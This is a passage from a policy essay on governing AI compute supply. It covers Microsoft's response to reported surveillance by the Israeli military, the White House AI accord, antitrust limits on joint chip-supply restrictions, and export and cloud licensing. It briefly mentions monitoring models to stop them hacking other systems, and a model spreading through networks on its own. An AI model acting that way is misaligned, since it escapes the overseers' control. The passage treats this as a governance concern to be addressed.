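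Microsoft changed its position because of a newspaper article. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Amnesty International identifies the military unit involved as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, and credits the investigation jointly to the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical consultants.

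The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They did not look at the stored files, because Microsoft does not open customers' content in investigations of this kind. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

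Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International points out that the company still supplied the ministry with other products, some for military purposes. The ministry also had contracts with other cloud companies, so Microsoft could end its own involvement in the surveillance but couldn't ensure that the surveillance stopped.

The precision of Microsoft's response appeals to defenders of private limits. The company switched off the services in question and left the others running, whereas a government blacklist would usually cover the whole organisation. The case helps them less on speed and knowledge. Fifty days passed between the article and the announcement, and Microsoft had found nothing in its first review. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

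A provider looking for a forbidden training run would have one advantage over Microsoft's reviewers, because thousands of chips working together for weeks produce a very large bill, which the provider can see without opening the customer's files. But it couldn't tell from the bill what the model was for, or whether the customer was training it for someone else.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

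The Trump administration gave company self-restraint its most formal endorsement on 29 September 2026, when the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The accord is one page long and has no legal force.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the accord. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, with controls to address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems or gaining access in unintended ways. An internal team must check that the controls work and that problems are fixed. The company must also bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee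 of its board must receive the reports. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

All these commitments concern a company's own models. Neither IANS nor Crowell & Moring reports any clause about the supply of compute. By their accounts, Nvidia did not promise to withhold chips from a developer that refuses an audit, and Google did not promise to suspend a cloud customer whose model breaks into other systems. The accord therefore places few limits on Nvidia's main business. A supply clause would also have had large gaps, because some of the biggest suppliers did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder,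 Jeff Bezos.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. El Cronista reported soon after the announcement that nothing the government had released gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

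The signatories accepted their first deadlines on 3 December, the day Huang testified in the Senate. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them, and none of the deadlines concerns chip sales or cloud rentals.

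### Lost sales and foreign chips

Nvidia's argument against tight legal controls is mainly economic. Suppose a cloud company in Jakarta cannot get a licence for Nvidia chips. To serve its customers, it buys from a Chinese designer instead, and that money helps pay for the designer's next chip. Programmers write software for the new hardware, which weakens the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, its own programming platform. In time the Chinese company can compete in countries that Washington never meant to restrict. Meanwhile, Nvidia has less revenue to spend on research.

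Nvidia extends the argument to software, saying in a statement that Yeni Şafak published that if the world's clouds rely on foreign hardware, the models and applications that run on it will be foreign-built too. BIS accepts part of this reasoning. NPR reports that when BIS released the remote-access rule, it said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

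How quickly buyers would switch depends on whether they can find a good substitute, and prices suggest that in 2026 they could not. A rack of B300 chips reportedly sold in China for more than four times the international price that TechRadar gives, and few buyers would pay that if a Chinese chip did the same job. Yet a price that high is also a strong incentive to build a substitute, so the economic argument is more persuasive for the next decade than for the next year.

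The claim about Nvidia's lost revenue is also weaker while chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting, although the foreign designer gains a customer either way.

A larger problem with using this argument to defend private limits is that it counts against any restriction on sales, whether suppliers or regulators impose it. A cloud company that fails Nvidia's 51% condition can turn to foreign chips just as easily as one that fails to get a licence. The argument favours suppliers over regulators only if suppliers will restrict fewer sales and choose the right ones to restrict.

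### When the supplier's interest differs from the public's

Critics of private limits doubt that further claim, because a supplier loses all the profit when it refuses a sale but would bear only part of any harm the sale caused. Suppose a chip order would earn $50 million in profit and carries a 1% chance of contributing to $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the profit, so the public would be better off without the sale. But if the seller expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its expected cost is $10 million, and it does better by going ahead, however well it knows its customer.

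The two interests sometimes coincide. Smith wrote that protecting privacy has business value because customers need to trust Microsoft's services, so a limit on surveillance may help sell them. A company has more reason to resist a limit that closes off a large market. NPR reports that Huang personally lobbied Trump to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China. He may sincerely believe that such sales are good for the United States, but Nvidia would profit from them either way.

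Nvidia has reportedly been willing to give up some sales that the law allowed. The 51% condition is one example, though Nvidia may have set it because it expected regulation. According to a newspaper column reproduced in Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*, the company also said during Huang's absence that it would stop selling H200 chips to China. It announced this during a scandal and under scrutiny from the US government, so it is weak evidence of what Nvidia would do without that pressure.

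Defenders can reply that governments have mixed motives too. According to the same column, the Trump administration allowed the H200 sales in return for 25% of the proceeds, which gave the government a financial stake in exports it was supposed to judge on security grounds. This is a fair objection to treating officials as impartial, but it doesn't make the supplier any more impartial. Congress can also scrutinise a published rule more easily than an unwritten sales condition.

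Nvidia now supports writing the remote-access rules into law, according to Business Today. One possible reason is that AMD can take an order that Nvidia refuses, whereas a law would stop both companies from filling it.

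## The case for putting industry agreements under public supervision

Before any law requires it, Nvidia and AMD could agree not to supply certain customers. If Google, Broadcom and the large cloud companies joined them, a developer they refused would have few other sources of computing power. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes such limits and a public authority approves and enforces them. The suppliers contribute their knowledge of chips and customers, and the authority adds outside checks and penalties. No one appears to have proposed a full scheme like this for AI compute, but US law offers two models. Suppliers would need official backing from the start, because competitors who restrict supply together risk breaking antitrust law.

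### Which joint limits are illegal

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make or sell less. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

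If Nvidia and AMD agreed to cap the number of chips each sells next year, they would be restricting output. If they agreed not to supply a particular developer, a court could treat that as a group boycott. Courts are most likely to condemn a boycott automatically when direct competitors act together and control something their target needs to compete. Advanced AI chips could well fit that description.

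A safety motive may not protect an industry agreement from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and a plaintiff who won could collect three times its losses.

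In September 2026 four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. Subscribers may struggle to prove their losses from a slower release, but a developer that Nvidia and AMD had both turned away could cite a cancelled order as evidence of its loss.

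Suppliers face less antitrust risk when each decides for itself. Since 1919 the Supreme Court has generally let a seller choose its customers and announce its conditions in advance, as long as it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. Nvidia could publish a rule against supplying developers that refuse a safety audit, and AMD could read the rule and adopt its own. If their executives had discussed the plan beforehand, though, a court could infer an agreement.

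Shared safety standards also carry less risk. Suppliers could write a common questionnaire for know-your-customer checks, then each decide independently how to act on the answers. They could probably warn each other about the signs of a front company. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies indicated that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends that statement as a model, but notes that it does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on output or release dates.

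The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead shows this with a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which AI developers would pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but a court could call a pact signed by all of them an output restriction. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Chip suppliers would have a similar problem if they all let one auditor decide which developers may buy. Felstead points out that verification and penalties for defectors make a pause more effective but also help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

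### Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership

Antitrust law can also worry a supplier that acts alone. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the AI Compute Partnership, which helps smaller cloud companies, or neoclouds, borrow money for data centres. These companies have to spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings, often before they have enough customers to satisfy lenders. Nvidia promised to rent capacity itself if a cloud company could not find another tenant. In return it wanted a share of the revenue above an agreed base rate. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint put the share at half. If the base rate were $2 an hour per chip and the cloud company charged $3, Nvidia would receive 50 cents. By 26 July Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments, typically for six years.

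Nvidia told some of the cloud companies to rent these chips only to approved customers, according to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. It also preferred several smaller AI companies to a single large tenant. Some cloud companies objected that they should be free to choose their own customers. Nvidia employees told current and potential customers that the programme could draw antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia reportedly paused some deals less than two months after the announcement, but the *Journal* could not learn exactly why.

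Nvidia denied pausing the programme. A spokeswoman said the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* points out that the *Journal* had not claimed Nvidia had abandoned the programme. The statement does not rule out that Nvidia put individual deals on hold.

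Courts usually apply the rule of reason to an agreement between a supplier and its customer, so the approved-customer condition was much less exposed to an antitrust challenge than a pact between Nvidia and AMD would be. Nvidia's large market share still makes its restrictions more likely to harm competition, and nothing in the reports suggests that it chose the condition for safety reasons. If Nvidia's staff worried about a term in its own contracts, its lawyers would presumably worry more about a joint limit with a competitor.

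### Exemptions and official guidance

AI developers have already asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law already left room for safety work, but offered a meeting to any leading lab with a concern.

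Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many welcomed guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Just Security warns that these letters often take months. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they had still not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May 2026. Even with guidance, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, so suppliers that wanted to commit to a joint limit would need a statute to protect them.

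### A voluntary agreement under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets companies make agreements for national defence that might otherwise break antitrust law. Suppose the Commerce Secretary wanted Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers to agree not to supply any developer that refuses a safety audit. The U.S. Code sets out the process for making such an agreement.

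1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and delegates the work to the Secretary. The Secretary needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting the companies.
2. The Secretary issues rules on how companies may develop and carry out agreements, after public notice and with the Attorney General's approval.
3. The companies draft their agreement at meetings that the Secretary or a delegate chairs, with the Attorney General and the FTC chairman or their delegates present. Officials give at least seven days' notice of each meeting and keep a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the subject is confidential.
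4. The Secretary certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. The companies carry out the agreement under supervision. A federal employee attends their meetings, and officials can inspect their records and change or end the agreement at any time.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless officials certify it again.

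If someone sued Nvidia under federal or state antitrust law, the company could defend itself by proving that it had acted under the agreement. The defence would cover only conduct within the agreement's scope, and only if the President or the Secretary had "actively supervised" the arrangement. A company that used the meetings to fix chip prices would have no protection. The Act also provides a defence to breach-of-contract claims in an emergency, which could help a supplier that had already promised chips to a developer it now had to refuse.

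The government used section 708 twice in 2026. In April the Justice Department approved an agreement for nuclear companies to work together on fuel supply, according to its *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*. The Federal Register (2026) lists three committees, covering fuel production, fuel use, and the industry's workforce and finances. The Pentagon also used section 708 to help munitions suppliers raise production. A senior official said it let them "essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026).

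Both programmes aim to increase supply, whereas an agreement on AI chips would restrict it. The Act's wording may allow such a restriction. Until 2009 it tied these agreements to preparedness programmes and the expansion of productive capacity, but Congress replaced that passage with the broader phrase "national defense". The heading of section 708, which governs the agreements, still refers to expanding supply, and a company denied chips could argue that Congress never meant to authorise a boycott. Expiry is less of a problem. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

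The main weakness of section 708 is that it allows companies to make agreements but doesn't require them to. AMD could decline to join, and the Act sets no fine for a member that leaves. Its antitrust defence also applies only in the United States, so SK Hynix and Samsung could still have to answer to South Korea's competition authority, and ASML to the European Union's.

### Electricity standards before and after the 2003 blackout

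Congress solved the problem of reluctant members in the electricity industry. Power companies share a connected grid, so a company that saves money on maintenance can cause a blackout in its neighbours' territory. After a large blackout in 1965, the companies set up a reliability council, which later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote operating standards but could do little more than pressure companies that ignored them.

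On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had failed to trim, and a software fault kept its operators from noticing. The failures spread and left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A task force of the two governments found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

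Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, chose NERC as the official standards body in 2006. NERC drafts each standard with the industry, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write the standard itself. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC can fine a company, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also act on its own. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

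Congress could set up a similar system for compute. A standards body might draft a rule that cloud companies must identify the real owner of any customer renting more than a certain number of chips. BIS could approve the rule, and every large supplier would have to follow it whether or not it belonged to the body. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Felstead makes the same argument about a law requiring developers to pause.

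But the electricity industry had used voluntary standards for almost four decades before it had mandatory ones, and its members broadly agreed on what a reliable grid was. Chip suppliers have no comparable agreement on which developers are too dangerous to supply. A power company also benefits when its own grid stays up, while a chip supplier that follows a strict limit loses sales. Even after the blackout, the first mandatory standards took nearly four years. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months, which at a constant rate would mean 11 doublings in that time.

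### Customer screening by DNA-synthesis companies

DNA-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and some of it could help a customer build a dangerous virus. Their screening resembles a limit on chip sales, because the seller must decide whether a particular buyer should have the product. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol. Members compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023.

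In 2024 the White House science office tried to spread screening among DNA-synthesis companies by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from those that screened their orders. A company that sold only to private customers could still ignore the rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, and the office missed that deadline. As of early 2026, no federal statute required every US DNA-synthesis company to screen orders.

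The consortium's example suggests that competitors can maintain a common screening standard for years without a legal mandate. But a customer that a member turns away can still try a company outside the consortium.

The table applies the four-part test for a binding limit to these precedents.

| Test | Section 708 agreement | US electricity standards since 2007 | US DNA-synthesis screening, early 2026 |
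|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule stated? | Yes, in an agreement that officials send to Congress | Yes, in published standards | Yes, in an industry protocol and government guidance |
| Can the supplier waive it? | It can decline to join, and the Act sets no penalty for leaving | No | Yes |
| Does an outsider check compliance? | Yes, the Attorney General and the FTC | Yes, NERC and FERC | No general government check |
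| Does a breach bring a penalty? | The company loses its antitrust defence | Yes, fines | No general legal penalty |

### Pachocki's common limits and Amodei's outline for legislation

The most prominent proposals for common limits in November 2026 concerned AI developers. Business Standard reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

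Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. For a text of N pieces, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. More training compute generally lowers perplexity, so a floor on it would indirectly limit how much compute a developer could usefully spend on training. But a developer with better methods could reach the floor with fewer chips, and a chip seller cannot work out a model's perplexity from sales records. A supplier could enforce such a limit only if an independent tester told it which developers had complied.

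Amodei published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" on 30 November. According to Common Dreams, the outline would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

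Like the White House Accord, both proposals apply to a developer's own models and place no duty on the companies that sell chips or rent them out. Amodei had suggested in September that developers could coordinate on how much compute they use for training, according to Holland & Knight, but that would still restrict the buyer rather than the seller. Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 proposal for conditional chip sales did concern sellers, but Vipra and Myers West do not describe it as a plan for an industry standards body. A legislator could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety certificate for every large chip order or cloud contract.

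### Whether the largest companies would benefit

Many critics suspect that dominant companies would use shared limits to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an exemption would strengthen the industry's largest companies.

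Even a rule that applies equally to everyone can have that effect. Suppose each developer had to pass a $5 million audit before it could buy advanced chips. The audit would cost 0.1% of the compute budget of a developer that spends $5 billion on compute, but 10% for one that spends $50 million. Some suppliers also have a financial interest in who passes. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. If they helped write the audit, they would be setting conditions for their partners' competitors.

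Vipra and Myers West argue more broadly that control of compute already gives a few companies economic and political power, including influence over who can build AI and what kind they build. Giving these companies an official role in deciding who may buy chips could add to that power. Vipra and Myers West point to nondiscrimination rules, which governments have used against monopolies over essential infrastructure. A law on compute could include such a rule, requiring suppliers to offer the same terms to every customer that meets the safety standard.

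Defenders of supervision can point to similar protections in existing laws. The electricity statute requires the standards body, NERC, to be independent of the companies it regulates. FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. Section 708 requires participants to be reasonably representative of their industry, and the Attorney General and the FTC must monitor them for anticompetitive effects.

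These protections depend on officials who are willing and able to use them. One contributor to the Chamber of Commerce's collection wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. Officials also know less than the industry about chips and customers, which is why the industry would draft the rules. The regulator may therefore miss a loophole that suppliers leave in a draft.

Companies can also influence the law that creates the system. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's outline, but said Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that, under Amodei's plan, companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", because regulators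 do not know how to reliably judge a model's future dangers. A supply rule that relied on the same judgement would have the same weakness.

Suppliers already have this power and use it without supervision, which is the best reply to the charge of private power. Under a supervised standard, a cloud company that lost its chips would have a published rule and a regulator to appeal to. Nvidia's 51% condition offers neither. This supports public control of supply limits, but it does not show that the industry should write the first draft. One of the Chamber's contributors wanted the government to regulate AI directly, before harm occurs, because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

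## The case for licensing chip exports and cloud rentals by law

Under a licensing law, a government decides who may buy or rent large amounts of compute, and suppliers check customers on its behalf. Other industries already work this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and stop illicit payments, both under rules the government sets. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for cloud companies.

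Licensing binds every supplier, so a customer that one seller turns away faces the same rules at the next. A government can also add up what a developer rents from several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own rentals.

The United States began requiring licenses for some cloud rentals only in November 2026, four years after it did so for chip exports, and lawyers dispute whether it had the power to license rentals.

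### Three designs for export licensing

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the most ambitious design. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but companies based in 18 allied countries could import them largely without one. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, stayed under much tighter controls. Most other countries had a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to the end of 2027. Small orders were exempt, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each final recipient, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

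BIS would also have approved data-centre operators in advance. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in many countries under a single authorisation. Companies from most other countries could apply for "national" status, which limited their total computing power. A universal operator had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's national cap.

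Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the approved-operator scheme, the exemption for small orders and a control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Advance approval survives on a smaller scale, because the November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, except in deals that involve only companies the US government has already approved.

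In March 2026, news reports described draft rules that would have sorted exports into tiers by the number of chips. This design is simple because a buyer can find its tier from the purchase order. But a thousand B300s have about 3.4 times the TPP of a thousand H100s. Unless BIS converted different chips into a common unit, each tier would allow more computing power with every new generation of chips. A fixed TPP threshold avoids this problem. Tiers would also need a rule against splitting one large order among several buyers. Instead of tiers, BIS's November rule combines a TPP threshold for Chinese customers' remote access with a short list of countries.

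The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more power without specifying where to set a threshold. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, license that access and punish violations. Officials would first have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

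The bill would also cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, which the November rule does not cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* reports that the bill is meant to bring some foreign access to computing power in the United States under export law, and that cloud companies would have to check their customers more closely.

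Republican and Democratic senators support a companion bill, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the measure had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill has still had some effect. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia had been warning customers about the bill for months. This supports the view that Nvidia set its 51% condition because it expected regulation.

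| | AI Diffusion Rule | March 2026 draft | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the limit? | The buyer's country and computing power, with separate terms for approved operators | The number of chips | BIS would decide after a finding of serious risk |
| Does it cover rentals? | Indirectly, through conditions on who may own and run data centres | Reported mainly as a control on chip exports | Yes, for foreign customers |
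| Status | Rescinded in November 2026 without enforcement | BIS did not adopt its tiers in the November rule | Passed the House; not law as of 18 November 2026 |

A licence can also carry detailed conditions, such as those BIS published in January 2026 for some chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to users in the United States. The exporter also had to ensure that production for China did not take foundry capacity away from American customers, and the Chinese recipient had to screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

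### Whether BIS can license a computing service

BIS's earlier view that computing capacity was a service outside its rules dates from a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of software on American servers that foreign users could run without downloading. Crowell & Moring point out that cloud companies have built their compliance programmes on this understanding for almost twenty years.

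BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, from which WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS then went ahead without one. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* is more cautious and refers to what "many perceive to be a gap" in BIS's authority.

The best defence of the November rule is that it regulates hardware. A server maker that ships chips to Thailand is exporting goods, and BIS has long required licences for goods that will be put to a forbidden use. On this view, serving too many Chinese customers is another forbidden use. BIS (2026) describes the rule as aligning protections on remote access with its existing controls on physical shipment.

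That defence is weaker for chips already installed. When a data centre replaces a European tenant with a Chinese one, no chip moves or changes hands, yet BIS counts the switch as a transfer. If a court rejected this reading, BIS could still control new shipments but would lose much of its power over installed chips.

BIS's claim about past rentals is even harder to defend. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that its 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. A cloud company accused of breaking that control could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that it could not have known the control covered its rentals.

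The courts may take a long time to settle whether BIS has authority over cloud rentals. The 2018 statute behind the export rules exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, so a judge may first hear the question when the government tries to punish someone. Congress could secure BIS's authority over future rentals sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act, although companies accused over earlier rentals could cite the new law as a sign that BIS had lacked that authority before.

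### Four roles for cloud companies

Heim and colleagues set out four roles for cloud companies, which the government could introduce separately.

A cloud company's first role is to secure its buildings and networks so that nobody can steal a customer's model or shut down the services that depend on it. Large providers already spend heavily on this because customers demand it, but Heim and colleagues think the most advanced models may justify minimum security standards set by law, like those for health and defence data.

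As a record-keeper, the cloud company stores basic information about who used its chips and how much they used. Officials could then trace a dangerous model to the company that trained it. The cloud company could keep most records itself and hand them to the government in response to a warrant, but report very large training runs automatically.

Verifying means checking whether a customer's claims are true. A cloud company might confirm a customer's identity, or compare the size of a training run with the figure the developer reported to a regulator.

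Enforcement is the most intrusive role for a cloud company, which could refuse to rent chips to an unlicensed developer or shut down a model that was spreading through computer networks on its own. Heim and colleagues envisage the company taking "predefined actions" when it finds a violation, so its staff would follow a rule instead of deciding each case. In the Israeli military case, by contrast, Microsoft interpreted its own terms, investigated the customer and chose the penalty.

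Heim and colleagues think cloud providers allow more precise control than chip exports, because a provider can allow one workload and refuse another. They stress that their proposal is a conceptual model that needs more legal and technical work before a government could apply it.

### Know-your-customer schemes

Two of the paper's co-authors, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, had already proposed a narrower scheme, based on banking rules, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Cloud companies would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would revise the threshold as chips and training methods improved.

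President Biden took up part of this idea in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a detailed rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identification requirement also rested on a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, so it could have gone ahead separately, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

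The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors say American companies need legal clarity before they can do so. The bill would make voluntary checks easier but not binding, since a company that reported nothing would break no law.

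### How a cloud company could measure a training run

A know-your-customer scheme needs a way to find the customers above its threshold. Suppose the law applies to training runs of 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about a fifth of an H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

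On 100,000 chips this takes about 694 hours, or 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million.

Working back from the bill to the number of operations is less certain, because the chips' useful speed depends on the customer's software. But the provider knows the chips' peak speed, and an H100 running at its peak would take about 14 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A customer that used fewer H100-hours than this can't have reached the threshold at 8-bit precision, so the provider could leave it alone. A customer that used 30 million might have reached it, so the provider would have to ask about the software or check how hard the chips were working.

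A customer can also run up a large bill without training a model. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 20,000 chips for a year uses 175 million chip-hours, two and a half times as many as the training run above. But a training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks and then stops, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell the two apart from billing information and basic technical data on how the hardware runs, without reading the customer's code.

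| Question about a customer | What billing and basic usage data show |
|---|---|
| Who is it? | The account holder, but not necessarily the owner behind a front company |
| How much computing power did it use? | Chip-hours exactly; operations only within a range |
| Was it training or running a model? | Probably, if the provider also has technical data on the workload |
| What data did it train on? | Nothing |
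| Did it carry out a required safety test? | Nothing |

The provider would currently need access to the customer's code and data to answer the last two questions. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" could eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technique needs more research.

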